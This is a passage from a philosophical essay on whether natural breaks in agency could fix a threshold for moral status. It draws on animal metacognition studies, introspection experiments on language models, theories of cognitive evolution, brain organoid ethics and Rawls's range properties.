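If the robot broke 10% of its parcels and η is 0.5, then *w* falls from 0.70 to 0.66. The robot keeps a record of its aim, judges that aim by the results and changes it. But η can be as small as we like, like the memristor's rate of adaptation, so the line between robots that revise their goals and robots that don't is again drawn at zero. We can also describe the robot as having always had the goal of being as fast as it can while breaking no more than 2% of parcels. On that description, it has never revised its goal and has only found better ways to achieve it.

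A woman who has trained for years to be a concert pianist gives up when her doctor tells her that practising is ruining her hands. Perhaps her ambition always had to fit in with a deeper goal, such as staying healthy. But unlike the robot, which has no way of questioning its 2%, she could have questioned the deeper goal too and decided that the music was worth a pair of ruined hands.

So a defender might say that a reflective agent is one that can revise every one of its goals. This is also a yes-or-no difference, but an agent that meets the condition is easy to build. We could add a routine that raises the robot's 2% limit when too many deliveries are late, and another that changes how much lateness counts as too much when *w* changes. Each of the robot's standards would then depend on another, with none fixed at the top, but the robot would hardly seem closer to the pianist. People, moreover,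 might not meet the condition, since it is far from clear that anyone could reason herself out of wanting to avoid agony.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, but he takes the drug anyway. He represents and assesses his desire, but the desire doesn't change, whereas the robot changes its goal without caring which goals it has. Frankfurt counts the addict as a person. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he explains that becoming responsible for our character depends on which desires we identify with, not on whether we produced them. A desire we have disowned may still move us to act, but it does so against our will.

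A theorist who puts a threshold at reflection therefore has to decide whether it requires being able to change one's goals or only identifying with them. The addict can presumably revise some of his other goals, so he may meet either requirement. But someone else might find all her desires as hard to change as the addict's craving, and regret most of them. It is hard to believe that we would owe her less than we owe people whose desires are easier to change. If we would owe her no less, the ability to revise goals is not what matters most about reflection.

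### Revision and mere change

The pianist could instead have lost her ambition because it faded, because she had a stroke, or because a rival slipped her a drug that made her indifferent to music. Her goals beforehand could be the same in every case, and so could her goals afterwards, but she revised her goal only if she gave it up because of something that counted against it. She would have gone on practising if the doctor had told her that her hands were fine, whereas the drug would have worked whatever the doctor said.

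Revising a goal means changing it in response to reasons. This responsiveness seems to come in degrees, since one pianist stops playing at the first twinge of pain and another only after her third operation.

In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished degrees of responsiveness to reasons in their work on responsibility for actions. An agent is *strongly* responsive if it would act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise, and *weakly* responsive if it would do so in at least one possible situation. They thought that moral responsibility requires something in between, which includes recognising reasons in a regular and understandable pattern. Applied to goals, the strong standard rules out every human being, since we all sometimes keep goals that we have good reason to drop. The weak standard is another threshold that only separates having none of an ability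 from having some. A pianist would pass it even if only a visit from an angel could make her reconsider her goals. The standard in between fits ordinary people well, but somebody has to judge how regular and understandable the pattern must be.

Formosa and colleagues argue that full autonomy requires the capacity to reflect on one's values and potentially change them, and they describe autonomy as a spectrum. In their view, the AI systems of the time resembled people raised under severe oppression, because training imposed values on them that they could not critically revise. But everyone gets their first goals from their genes and upbringing, and people raised under oppression sometimes question what they were taught. Any deep difference between people and these systems must therefore lie in the ability to question a goal, not in where the goal came from.

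### Monkeys that turn down a test

Animals can't tell us what they think of their goals. Experimenters have mostly studied the simpler question of whether animals can tell how much they know. That ability is one kind of *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking.

In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and then, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from several others. Before most tests, the monkeys could decline and take a smaller but guaranteed reward, but the remaining tests were mandatory. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on the mandatory ones. When Hampton occasionally left out the first picture, so they had nothing to remember, they declined much more often. He concluded that the monkeys knew when they remembered.

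In other experiments, J. David Smith and colleagues let monkeys and a dolphin skip perceptual judgments, and the animals mostly skipped those where the answer was hard to see or hear. An animal could do that by learning which pictures or sounds tend to go unrewarded, without monitoring its own mind. Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw it, so they couldn't avoid tests that looked hard.

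However, Hampton's results also have an associative explanation. A monkey could learn to decline a test when its memory is faint, just as it could learn to decline when a red light comes on. Suppose that the strength of a memory, *m*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the chance of picking the right picture out of four is 0.25 + 0.75*m*. A monkey that has to take every test will get 62.5% right. If it declines whenever *m* is below 0.4, it will get 77.5% right on the tests it takes. This rule produces the pattern Hampton found, even though the monkey has no thoughts about its memory. In 2008 the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that first-order explanations of this sort, which don't involve thoughts about thoughts, could account for the evidence of metacognition in animals.

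Singh and colleagues say that progress in this debate eventually required combining behavioural evidence with evidence from the brain. They cite a 2008 study in which Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to judge which of two odours was stronger in a mixture. The activity of some neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex reflected how confident a rat should be in the choice it had just made. So a rat's brain carries a signal about the quality of the rat's decisions, but it is still an open question whether the rat represents that signal as being about a decision.

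At most, these experiments show that animals keep track of what they know. A monkey that declines a test because it has forgotten the picture isn't asking whether the reward is worth wanting. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who sorts animals into types of agent, credits great apes with some ability to monitor their own decisions, but that also falls well short of assessing a goal. A creature may have some parts of metacognition without others, as seems to be the case with planning in language models, so it could monitor its memory without being able to monitor its desires.

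### Can language models observe themselves?

Language models produce fluent descriptions of their own goals, but they were trained on text in which people describe theirs, so these descriptions are weak evidence about the models' goals. To get better evidence, researchers alter a model's internal state and check whether its descriptions change to match.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the resulting pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the word, and identify the thought correctly. If it mentioned the word first, it might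 only have noticed what it was writing.

At the best setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor any other released model Lindsey tested falsely reported one. Injecting the same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. When the injection was too weak, the model tended not to detect it, and when it was too strong, the injected word dominated the answer or the text became garbled. Sometimes the model answered that it had noticed nothing but still wrote about the injected concept.

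In another experiment, more relevant to goals, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks something like its earlier intentions before it accepts a word as its own.

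Lindsey describes introspective awareness as "not binary", since a system might be aware of only some of its states and only in some contexts. He also acknowledges that he has not directly shown that the models represent their own states, which is what matters most here.

Singh and colleagues argue that such models may be detecting only that something is odd. They repeated the test on other models and added a condition in which they left the model's internal activity alone but used a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often tell injections from normal trials, but they also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. Even when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

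Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity exceeds a certain level would detect many injections without any self-monitoring.

According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that a concept has been injected but can't identify it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues report evidence against this from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Identifying all nine perfectly would take 3.2 bits, but a general sense that something was odd would carry no information about which concept it was.

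Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the model reported only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. Signs of detection were already present inside the model when it denied noticing anything. If a threshold for moral status depended on how often a model correctly reports its own states, reading one document could move the model across it. It would be better to base the threshold on an underlying capacity, but a theorist would then need to say how easy that capacity must be to bring out.

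None of these experiments tests whether a model can assess a goal. The closest is a 2025 study, described by Singh and colleagues, in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, though they could have done so from stored knowledge rather than by inspecting the decision as it happened. Either way, reporting the weight given to a feature such as price is different from assessing whether price should matter that much.

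A system also needs reasonably stable goals before it can revise them. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that the choices of larger models fitted a single ranking more closely. But a ranking may be consistent only because the model never revises it. Better evidence that a model can revise its goals would be that it changes its ranking in response to good objections but not bad ones, and keeps the change in later conversations.

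Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls's two moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a complete life. In their view, a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. There is no obvious number of minutes or years it would have to run before it could be one.

Lindsey and Singh and colleagues tested older models, so their experiments also provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

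### Infants and other animals

If moral status began at reflective goal revision, newborn babies and most animals would have none. Frankfurt says that small children and animals follow their strongest impulses without caring what sort of creature that makes them. He was explaining what it takes to be a responsible person, and didn't conclude that we may treat babies however we like. But someone who used his distinction as a threshold for moral status would have to explain why it is wrong to hurt a baby for fun.

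Korsgaard offers an answer for infants in *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), while defending the moral standing of animals. She argues that an infant is a being at an early stage of its life, not a different kind of being from an adult. Moral standing, on her view, belongs to the subject of the whole life, including the part in which it can reason. But a baby who will die within a week will never be able to reason. To include that baby, one has to appeal, as Korsgaard does for people with severe mental disorders, to how a being of its kind *should* function. Its standing would then depend on what kind of being it is, not on any agency it has or will have.

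The same answer doesn't cover a healthy dog, which will never reflect on its goals and isn't failing to function as a dog should. Korsgaard includes dogs for a different reason. She thinks that when we act, we treat our own good as worth pursuing because things can be good or bad for us, and things can be good or bad for other animals too. So she gives moral standing to all sentient beings. She also denies that humans matter more than other animals, because she thinks that things can only be important *to* someone, and that there is no neutral point of view from which to rank those to whom things matter. Although Korsgaard is one of the strongest defenders of the idea that reflection differs in kind, she doesn't use it to mark where moral status begins or to give humans a higher level of it.

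Others can still say that reflection brings a higher level of status, or at least additional claims. This is easiest to defend for claims that depend on reflection. The rival who drugs the pianist wrongs her even if she is happier afterwards, because he changes her goals without giving her a chance to assess them. If mice never assess their goals, removing a mouse's taste for cheese might harm it but could not wrong it in this way.

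This is a reason to link a particular right to reflection, but it doesn't establish how much reflection the right requires. A child of six can decide that she no longer wants to be the sort of person who tells on her brother, and at sixteen she may question her religion and her choice of career. A doctor deciding whether she is old enough to refuse an operation won't be able to identify a particular age at which she began to reflect.

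## Did agency in animals evolve in steps?

Children learn to question their goals over several years, but that ability took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Some theorists think it evolved in a few large steps. The case for a natural break in agency would be stronger if theories based on different evidence agreed on where those steps fall, and weaker if they disagreed.

### Five ways to organise a nervous system

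Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, look at how information flows through nervous systems. They describe five kinds of organisation, which they call computational architectures:

- *Decentralised.* Hydras, jellyfish and corals have a net of neurons but no brain, and local parts of the net link nearby senses to nearby muscles. The net coordinates a large body faster than drifting chemicals could. It also allows simple learning, such as getting used to a harmless touch.
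- *Centralised.* Nematodes (tiny roundworms), flatworms and tardigrades have a brain in the head, close to the main sense organs. Information flows mostly one way, from the senses through the brain to the body. This makes it possible to control limbs, to combine several senses and to learn that a signal matters only in a certain context.
- *Recurrent.* In insects, later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it connect events separated in time. It can also make basic predictions of what its actions will lead to.
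- *Laminated.* Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives have several recurrent systems that run in parallel and influence one another. These animals can use the same information for several purposes at once, and can model the consequences of an action in more detail and over different timescales.
- *Reflective.* Humans can represent how their own thinking is organised and reorganise it to suit the task. They can learn a better way of solving a kind of problem as well as the solution to a particular one, and can pass on such methods in words.

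Barron and colleagues count a change as a major transition if it altered what could evolve afterwards. They don't think a useful new ability is enough. Ordinary natural selection explains an ability that helped the animals that first had it, but can't explain why an ability arose if the benefit came only to their distant descendants, because selection doesn't act on future benefits.

They suggest that new architectures spread because they did existing jobs with less energy. Suppose that a signal loops ten times through the same 100 neurons, each connected to all the others. That takes about 10,000 connections, while a one-way network would need about 100,000 because every pass requires a new set. Loops save energy, and they became useful for memory only later.

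So the first animals with a new architecture may have had no new abilities. Two animals on either side of a transition could behave identically and differ only in what their descendants might become. That is a good reason for a biologist to classify them separately, but it would be odd to think we owe one of them more for that reason.

### Tomasello's levels of control

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello treats agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them and monitor their progress. Spinuzzi (2023) explains that each system has a goal, a way of perceiving the situation, and a way of comparing the two and deciding what to do. In a thermostat, these are the dial, the thermometer and the switch. Tomasello's agents, however, have a hierarchy of such systems, and more complex agents have more levels of control.

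His example of an animal with no agency is the nematode *C. elegans*, according to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, part of a series of blog posts on the book. The worm moves along, and food either enters its mouth or doesn't. He then distinguishes four types of agent:

- *Goal-directed agents* first appeared among early vertebrates, and lizards are the living example. As emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* explains, a lizard that wants food has to leave its hiding place, go where there are insects and spot a particular one. It controls what it does by checking it against its goal.
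- *Intentional agents* first appeared among early mammals, and squirrels are the living example. They have an executive level of control, which considers possible actions before choosing one.
- *Rational agents* first appeared among early apes. They have a reflective level that monitors the executive one. In an example that emptywheel describes, an ape finds that a method that works for most blocks fails for one, and tries to work out why.
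- *Socially normative agents* are human. They form joint goals, and the partners control their behaviour together. Kling, in *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, repeats Tomasello's comparison of a chimpanzee, which takes its reward and leaves if it gets it first, with a young child, who carries on until her partner has been rewarded too.

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) calls these forms of organisation "qualitatively distinct". This is a stronger claim than saying that each form is more complex than the last.

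Tomasello's *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024) describes parallel stages in children. Babies are goal-directed agents from birth, and they represent and learn about what is actually the case. At 9 to 12 months they become intentional agents, who can also imagine what is possible. At 3 to 4 years they become metacognitive agents, who can also think about what must or ought to be. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), reviewing his earlier work, describe a later change at 6 to 7 years, when children exchange reasons and others can hold them accountable for what they do.

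Child development doesn't exactly parallel the evolution of agency as Tomasello describes it. In his account, apes monitored their own decisions long before humans shared goals, but children share goals at 9 to 12 months, well before they monitor their own decisions. Even an exact parallel would be weak evidence for natural breaks, because Tomasello uses the same theory to divide both histories into stages.

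### Do the two lists agree?

The table shows which living animals each theory separates.

| Animals compared | Barron and colleagues | Tomasello |
|---|---|---|
| Hydras and nematodes | Centralised brain | Presumably no boundary |
| Nematodes and lizards | Recurrence, then lamination | Goal-directed agency |
| Lizards and squirrels | No boundary | Intentional agency |
| Squirrels and great apes | No boundary | Rational agency |
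| Great apes and humans | Reflection | Socially normative agency |

Both theories separate nematodes from lizards and great apes from humans. Given that Barron and colleagues separate three of the five pairs and Tomasello separates four, two is the smallest overlap they could have. (A different choice of animals would change the count.)

Neither agreement is impressive, because nematodes and lizards differ in so many ways that almost any theory of agency would put a boundary somewhere between them. Barron and colleagues put two boundaries there, with insects between them. Tomasello traces the lineage that led to humans, which does not include insects or octopuses.

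The theories also disagree about what changed between apes and humans. Barron and colleagues say that humans became able to represent and reorganise their own thinking. Tomasello says that humans began to share goals and norms, and he thinks apes already have a reflective level of control. People have an interest in finding something special about humans, and Barron and colleagues themselves warn that people who propose transitions tend to favour changes that make humans unique.

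They wouldn't think this mismatch refutes either theory. They say there is "no easy mapping" between their transitions and those on other lists, because theirs are changes in architecture rather than in particular abilities. Each list could be accurate about its own subject. But then the steps in one are not evidence for the steps in the other, and a theorist looking for a threshold for moral status has to choose between them.

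### A tower that turns into a tree

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, asks which mental abilities had to evolve in a fixed order. He finds a plausible order for the earliest steps, with learning by association coming before learning by trial and error. Many animals can learn by association that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Researchers have found trial-and-error learning in fewer animals. In a 2013 survey of invertebrates by Clint Perry and colleagues, every animal known to learn by trial and error could also learn by association, but not the reverse.

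These kinds of learning plausibly depend on different mechanisms. Suppose an animal that can only learn by association happens to knock a lever that releases food. It can learn that food follows when the lever goes down, but this gives it no reason to push the lever again. To do that, it would need a mechanism that lets the results of an action affect whether it repeats the action. Godfrey-Smith thinks animals probably evolved such a mechanism several times.

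But this boundary doesn't match either list. The survey reports trial-and-error learning in bees and crickets but not in wasps, although Barron and colleagues' scheme groups all three together as insects. Perhaps nobody had tested wasps properly, as Godfrey-Smith would readily admit. Other cases are borderline. Nematodes learn to avoid food that made them sick, which could be either kind of learning. Sea anemones become less bold after losing a fight, even in situations unrelated to fighting.

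Godfrey-Smith thinks abilities follow an order only up to trial-and-error learning, and then branch off in different directions. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects, and can apply the rule to objects of new sizes. Tortoises and stingrays can imitate. Octopuses find their way home by routes they didn't take on the way out, so they may have mental maps.

Understanding causes may be another branch. If you see the wind shake a tree and fruit fall, you may realise that you could shake the tree yourself to get fruit. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a puzzle box that could be solved by similar reasoning. Two-year-old children solved it, but New Caledonian crows, which are famous for using tools, did not.

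On this view, a bee might be good at abstraction and poor at causal reasoning, while another animal might be the reverse. Neither would be higher up the tower, so a threshold on a single scale has the same problem here as with the self-repairing bacterium and the AI system that plans. Godfrey-Smith accepts that further work might find one crucial innovation behind several of the branches.

### Can the steps themselves be gradual?

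Barron and colleagues say that a major transition doesn't have to be sudden. They also acknowledge that nematodes have some recurrent connections, although information in their brains flows mainly one way. So the boundary between centralised and recurrent brains depends on how much recurrence a brain has.

The strength of loops matters as well as their number. If a loop returns a share *w* of a signal on each round, then after five rounds 0.001% of the signal is left when *w* is 0.1, 3% when *w* is 0.5, and 59% when *w* is 0.9. A signal lasts forever only if *w* is 1. That is a non-arbitrary threshold, but an insect that has to remember a smell for a few seconds doesn't need a loop that strong.

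Experts also disagree about where some animals belong. Barron and colleagues use a flatworm to illustrate the centralised architecture, but Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, lists flatworms and jellyfish among the animals whose nervous systems lack much integration. They may have had different flatworms in mind, but one would expect such disagreement if centralisation comes in degrees. Some jellyfish have clusters of neurons and small sensory centres, which look like local steps towards a brain.

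Nejad Kourki also finds stages before the first neurons. A sponge has no nervous system, but its cells signal to their neighbours and contract together in a slow "sneeze" that changes the flow of water through its body. Placozoans, which are tiny flat animals, have an upper layer of cells that contracts to help them feed. These cells help with coordination but also have other functions. Neurons specialise in coordination, so placozoans seem to have developed a little of that specialisation without having neurons.

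In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that complex new traits don't appear all at once. His main concern is felt experience, which he infers must also have arisen gradually if it depends entirely on physical processes. He compares it to life, which people might once have thought was simply present or absent. Viruses have some features of living things and lack others, so biologists have learned to ask about metabolism and reproduction separately. Someone could treat agency the same way, asking whether an animal learns from results, whether it plans and whether it questions its goals, without asking whether it is really an agent.

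There could still be natural breaks. Godfrey-Smith allows that gradual biological change could in principle produce something like a phase transition, or like the betting agent's switch. But a list of stages doesn't show where such a break happened or what caused it.

### The animals that are missing

Godfrey-Smith points out that no living animal has half a nervous system. Nearly all have a recognisable one, and the rest have none. Yet he thinks nervous systems "were almost certainly built slowly". If so, some animals once had partly built ones, and we see a clean division only because those animals died out or evolved into something else.

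The gap between apes and humans could also have arisen gradually. They had a common ancestor perhaps six million years ago, which is about 250,000 generations at 25 years each. If a score for the ability to reflect rose from 20 to 100 over that time, the average rise per generation would be 0.0003, far too small to notice between a mother and her daughter. The rise needn't have been steady, but we can't infer a leap from the difference between living apes and humans.

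One could object that some intermediates are missing because they wouldn't work. A partly evolved brain, for example, might be useless. Such a gap would be a much better candidate for a natural break than one left by extinction, because it would depend on what is possible rather than on which animals happened to survive.

But evolution gives a reason to doubt this. If the ancestors of insects went from one-way brains to looping brains in small steps, then the animals at every step lived long enough to have offspring. Barron and colleagues' account requires something like this gradual change, since they explain the transitions by ordinary selection for efficiency. Only a sudden change, such as a single mutation with a very large effect, would have left no intermediates. It is hard to check which of these happened, because brains rarely fossilise.

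Engineers may be able to fill some of the gaps. In a simulated network, they can set the strength of every loop to any value and combine features in ways that no animal does. Barron and colleagues say that an ordinary computer already has a reflective architecture, because its programs can change their own instructions, though programmers rarely use this ability. In animals, reflection was the last transition, but a laptop has a reflective architecture without having any goals.

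### From architecture to moral consideration

Brain organoids are small pieces of tissue that scientists grow from human stem cells and that develop some features of a brain. They could provide another way to build intermediates. In *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, Boyd (2024) uses the five architectures to help decide when an organoid might matter morally.

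Other researchers have looked for features in organoids that resemble the basis of consciousness in human brains. Boyd thinks this could mislead, because an organoid may develop very differently from a human brain. An organoid could be conscious by some other means, or have similar structures without being conscious.

Boyd proposes to find out how information flows through an organoid, infer which abilities its architecture could support, and then test for those abilities. In one study, some neurons in organoids mainly sent signals, others mainly received them, and others passed them on. He suggests that this directional flow could support responses like those of animals with centralised brains. Nobody had reported recurrent flow in an organoid when he wrote.

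He suspects that recurrence is necessary for an "evaluative stance", which he treats as roughly what ethicists mean by sentience. To be frustrated, for example, a being may have to compare what is happening with what it expected, and that may require feedback. He admits that no data yet confirm this link. He concludes that an organoid with a recurrent architecture would deserve "non-negligible" moral consideration if there were also evidence of a meaningful evaluative stance.

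Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The organoid has a recurrent architecture.
2. A recurrent architecture can support an evaluative stance.
3. Tests indicate that this organoid has an evaluative stance.
4. Any being with an evaluative stance deserves some moral consideration.
5. So this organoid probably deserves some moral consideration.

Step 4 is a moral premise, and no discovery about information flow could establish it. Boyd takes it from his work with Lipshitz, which links aspects of consciousness to the philosopher Stefan Gosepath's criteria for moral status. Someone who thinks only rational beings matter could accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion.

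The conclusion also follows from steps 3 and 4 alone. The architecture helps researchers decide what to test for and how far to trust the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten recurrent organoids has an evaluative stance but only one in a thousand centralised ones does, and that a positive test result is 20 times as likely in an organoid with an evaluative stance as in one without. A positive result would then make the probability of an evaluative stance 69% for a recurrent organoid but only 2% for a centralised one.

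So Boyd's moral premise is closer to a sentience view than to an agency view, and he doesn't claim that recurrence confers moral status. He also leaves open how much consideration such an organoid would deserve, and how to tell which architecture a particular organoid has. The second question may be hard, since he expects organoids to acquire more structured flows of information gradually. A laboratory could well grow one with only a few weak loops.

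## Would a natural break in agency carry moral weight?

Boyd needed a moral premise to get from an organoid's architecture to its moral status. Anyone who wants to rest a threshold on a natural break in agency needs one too, and probably two. The full argument runs:

1. There is a natural break in agency at a certain point.
2. What begins at that point is the status-conferring property.
3. The beginning of that property justifies a change in moral status as large as the theory claims.
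4. So moral status, or a higher level of it, begins at that point.

Scientists can test premise 1, and so far the evidence for it is mixed. The best candidates for a natural break are differences in mechanism, such as having an internal plan or lacking one, but most of those mechanisms can be arbitrarily weak. Even if someone finds a better candidate, premises 2 and 3 could still be false.

### Natural differences that don't matter

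The difference between blood groups A and O is a clear natural break, but nobody thinks that people in group A matter more. People in group O lack a working version of an enzyme that people in group A have. Nobody chose this division, and rescaling can't remove it. Genetic tests and blood tests give the same results, and the difference explains who can safely give blood to whom.

A natural break can be morally irrelevant even when it lies within something that matters morally, as agency may and blood groups do not. Human pain, for example, travels along two kinds of nerve fibre. Fibres with a fatty coating carry the sharp pain you feel first when you stub your toe, and fibres without one carry the ache that follows. Pain matters if anything does, but the ache doesn't count for less because a different kind of fibre carried it.

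The betting agent's sudden switch to using evidence is a similar example for agency. The jump is real, but the agent has the same goal and abilities before and after it. It would be absurd if a small fall in the price of information gave the agent moral status.

Premise 2 therefore needs an argument from moral philosophy about why the thing that begins at the break matters. Floris and Timmer set out one such argument on behalf of their opponents in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. We may have a duty to respect the choices of autonomous beings. A being that falls just short of being able to choose has no choices for us to respect. So this duty begins where choice begins, and nobody has to explain why it doesn't begin one step earlier. That seems a good argument, provided that there is a point where choice begins.

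### Rawls's circle

Some philosophers think equality needs no natural break, because a graded capacity can support a yes-or-no property. Rawls called this a *range property*. In his example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. Likewise, everyone who has a conception of the good and enough of a sense of justice is equally a person, even though some people have a better sense of justice than others. Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, adds the example of residence. Someone who lives a mile inside the border is as much a resident of the country as someone who lives in the middle.

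Jeremy Waldron and Ian Carter are the best-known recent defenders of this idea. *The Problem of Basic Equality* (Kirby 2024) describes how Waldron finds range properties in Hobbes and Locke. For Hobbes, people differ in bodily strength, but each is a mortal threat that the others can't dismiss. For Locke, people differ in how well they reason, but each can come to know God through abstract thought.

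Carter tries to explain why differences above the threshold shouldn't count. He thinks that once people meet an absolute minimum standard of moral agency, we owe them "opacity respect", which means that we shouldn't look inside them and grade their capacities. He fears that doing so would explain away the agency that makes it appropriate to praise, blame or resent them. Kirby doubts this. When a common-law court finds a killer guilty of manslaughter rather than murder because provocation made him lose control, it has looked inside him and still holds him responsible. Christiano, in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, points out that we would have to look inside people anyway to find out whether they meet the minimum. He also thinks opacity respect shows at most that we should treat people *as if* they were equals.

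Even if Carter is right, his argument doesn't determine where the minimum lies. All the points inside Rawls's circle, which has a radius of 1, are equally inside it, but the same would be true if the radius were 1.01. Floris and Timmer make essentially this reply when they argue that a yes-or-no property inherits the arbitrariness objection from the graded properties it rests on.

Christiano thinks a real threshold needs more than this. He says we normally speak of a threshold when "some remarkable new properties appear". The capacities at the threshold should be hugely different from those just before it and negligibly different from those well beyond it. He finds no defence of such a discontinuity in Rawls. His own candidate is the capacity to reflect on the norms that govern one's behaviour and beliefs, which he thinks other higher mammals lack.

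Kirby calls the property of having any amount of something a *bare property*. Having a length is a bare property, whereas being more than ten metres long is a range property, because someone has to choose the ten-metre cutoff. On Christiano's view, a certain level of ordinary reasoning matters because some capacity to reflect first appears there. This is the natural-break strategy in different terms, and it does answer the objection that the threshold's location is arbitrary.

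But reflection comes in degrees too. Kirby asks why, if having some of it gives a person a right not to be used as a mere means, having more doesn't give a stronger right. *The problem of equal moral status* rejects the assumption behind this question that every variation in a valuable property calls for a matching variation in our response. There seem to be exceptions. For example, you need some understanding to accept a promise, but a promise to a brilliant person is no more binding than a promise to an ordinary one. Someone who gives this reply still has to explain why the first trace of reflection should change so much when further increases change nothing.

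### Why water freezes where it does

Floris and Timmer say that moral status couldn't begin at a threshold in the way that an engine overheats once it reaches a certain temperature. Natural laws explain where engines overheat and where water freezes, and social conventions explain the pass mark in an exam. But no natural law makes moral personhood begin at a certain level of capacity, and leaving the matter to convention would be dangerous, since conventions have upheld a great deal of prejudice.

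A defender of natural breaks can accept all this. She can do without a natural law about moral status if she has a theory that explains where agency, or some form of it, begins, and a moral argument that this form of agency matters. The argument about respecting choices works this way.

Floris and Timmer reply that we have no such theory for autonomy. We know what it is for water to be frozen, but we have no equally clear account of what autonomy is or which capacities produce it. Experiments can show which beings meet a given standard of autonomy, but not what the standard should be.

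They are right about the present state of knowledge, but it doesn't follow that no theory could tell us whether autonomy has a natural threshold. Water has a freezing point that nobody chose. Molten glass gets steadily stiffer as it cools, and engineers often count it as solid once its viscosity reaches 10¹² pascal-seconds, about a thousand trillion times that of water. Both end up hard, and before people had a good theory of solids they couldn't have known that only one has a natural point of hardening. Autonomy could turn out to have a natural threshold, as water does, or only one that people choose, as with glass.

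Here is an invented example of a theory that would make autonomy more like water. Suppose that whenever a being reconsiders one of its goals, this leads it to reconsider *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, a single doubt leads it to review

$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

goals on average, counting the first. That is 2 goals when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, a chain of questioning can go on forever, if the being has an unlimited supply of goals. So there is a critical point at *R* = 1, as there is for a nuclear chain reaction, and the theory explains why it lies there.

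This would answer the demand for a law, but two difficulties remain. The theory explains where endless self-questioning begins, but someone would still have to argue that autonomy consists of it. A person whose doubts usually run out after a hundred goals seems autonomous enough. The change at the critical point is also slight. If the number of further doubts varies randomly around an average of *R* (following a Poisson distribution), the chance that a doubt sets off an endless chain is zero up to *R* = 1, about 2% at 1.01 and about 18% at 1.1.

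The first difficulty might be overcome. Scientists often replace a rough everyday concept with a precise one that explains more, and philosophers of agency might do the same. If one specification of autonomy explained how beings behave, learn and recover from mistakes much better than similar specifications did, that would be a reason to prefer it. But the moral argument would then have to show that autonomy in this improved sense matters morally, and people's intuitions about the value of autonomy are about the rough concept.

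### Properties that click

In a footnote, Floris and Timmer discuss what they call "click" views. On these views, the underlying capacities come in degrees, but only certain configurations of them produce the property that confers moral status. Similarly, a key that lifts only four of a lock's five pins to the right height does not partly open the lock.

They object first that a click view has to explain independently why only those configurations produce the property. This is easy for the lock, because we can see the fifth pin blocking it. Second, they think click views may be plausible for something as rudimentary as consciousness, but are much less so for autonomy or rational agency, and they know of no click theory of either.

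One could argue that agency is the more promising case, because we can often say why its parts need one another. Wilcox's rat, for example, has a reason to go somewhere only if it has both a desire for food and a map. Nobody can explain in this way how brain processes combine to produce an experience. But a rat with a vague map and a faint desire can act for a reason only now and then, and badly, so the agency that appears when the two combine may be very slight.

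If the parts themselves didn't come in degrees, this problem would disappear. Floris and Timmer argue that some arbitrariness would remain, because a theorist would still have to choose which yes-or-no properties belong on the list. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, thought that every living thing has moral status because it is a "teleological center of life", and his list included reproducing its kind and adapting to changes in its environment. But most mules are infertile, and it is hard to see why they should matter less than horses. Floris and Timmer's revised objection is that one set of properties is enough for moral status, a slightly different set isn't, and nothing justifies the difference.

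This version is weaker than the original. One degree on a long scale is a small difference by definition, but one missing item on a short list may be a very large difference, as the fifth pin is. A theorist can also defend each item by explaining what goes wrong without it. For example, if a system forms and evaluates plans that never influence what it does, we have good reason to deny that it plans its actions. So a list of strictly yes-or-no components could probably be defended against the charge of arbitrariness. The main difficulty is finding such components, since the components of agency that researchers have examined come in degrees of strength or reliability.

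### How much can a small difference justify?

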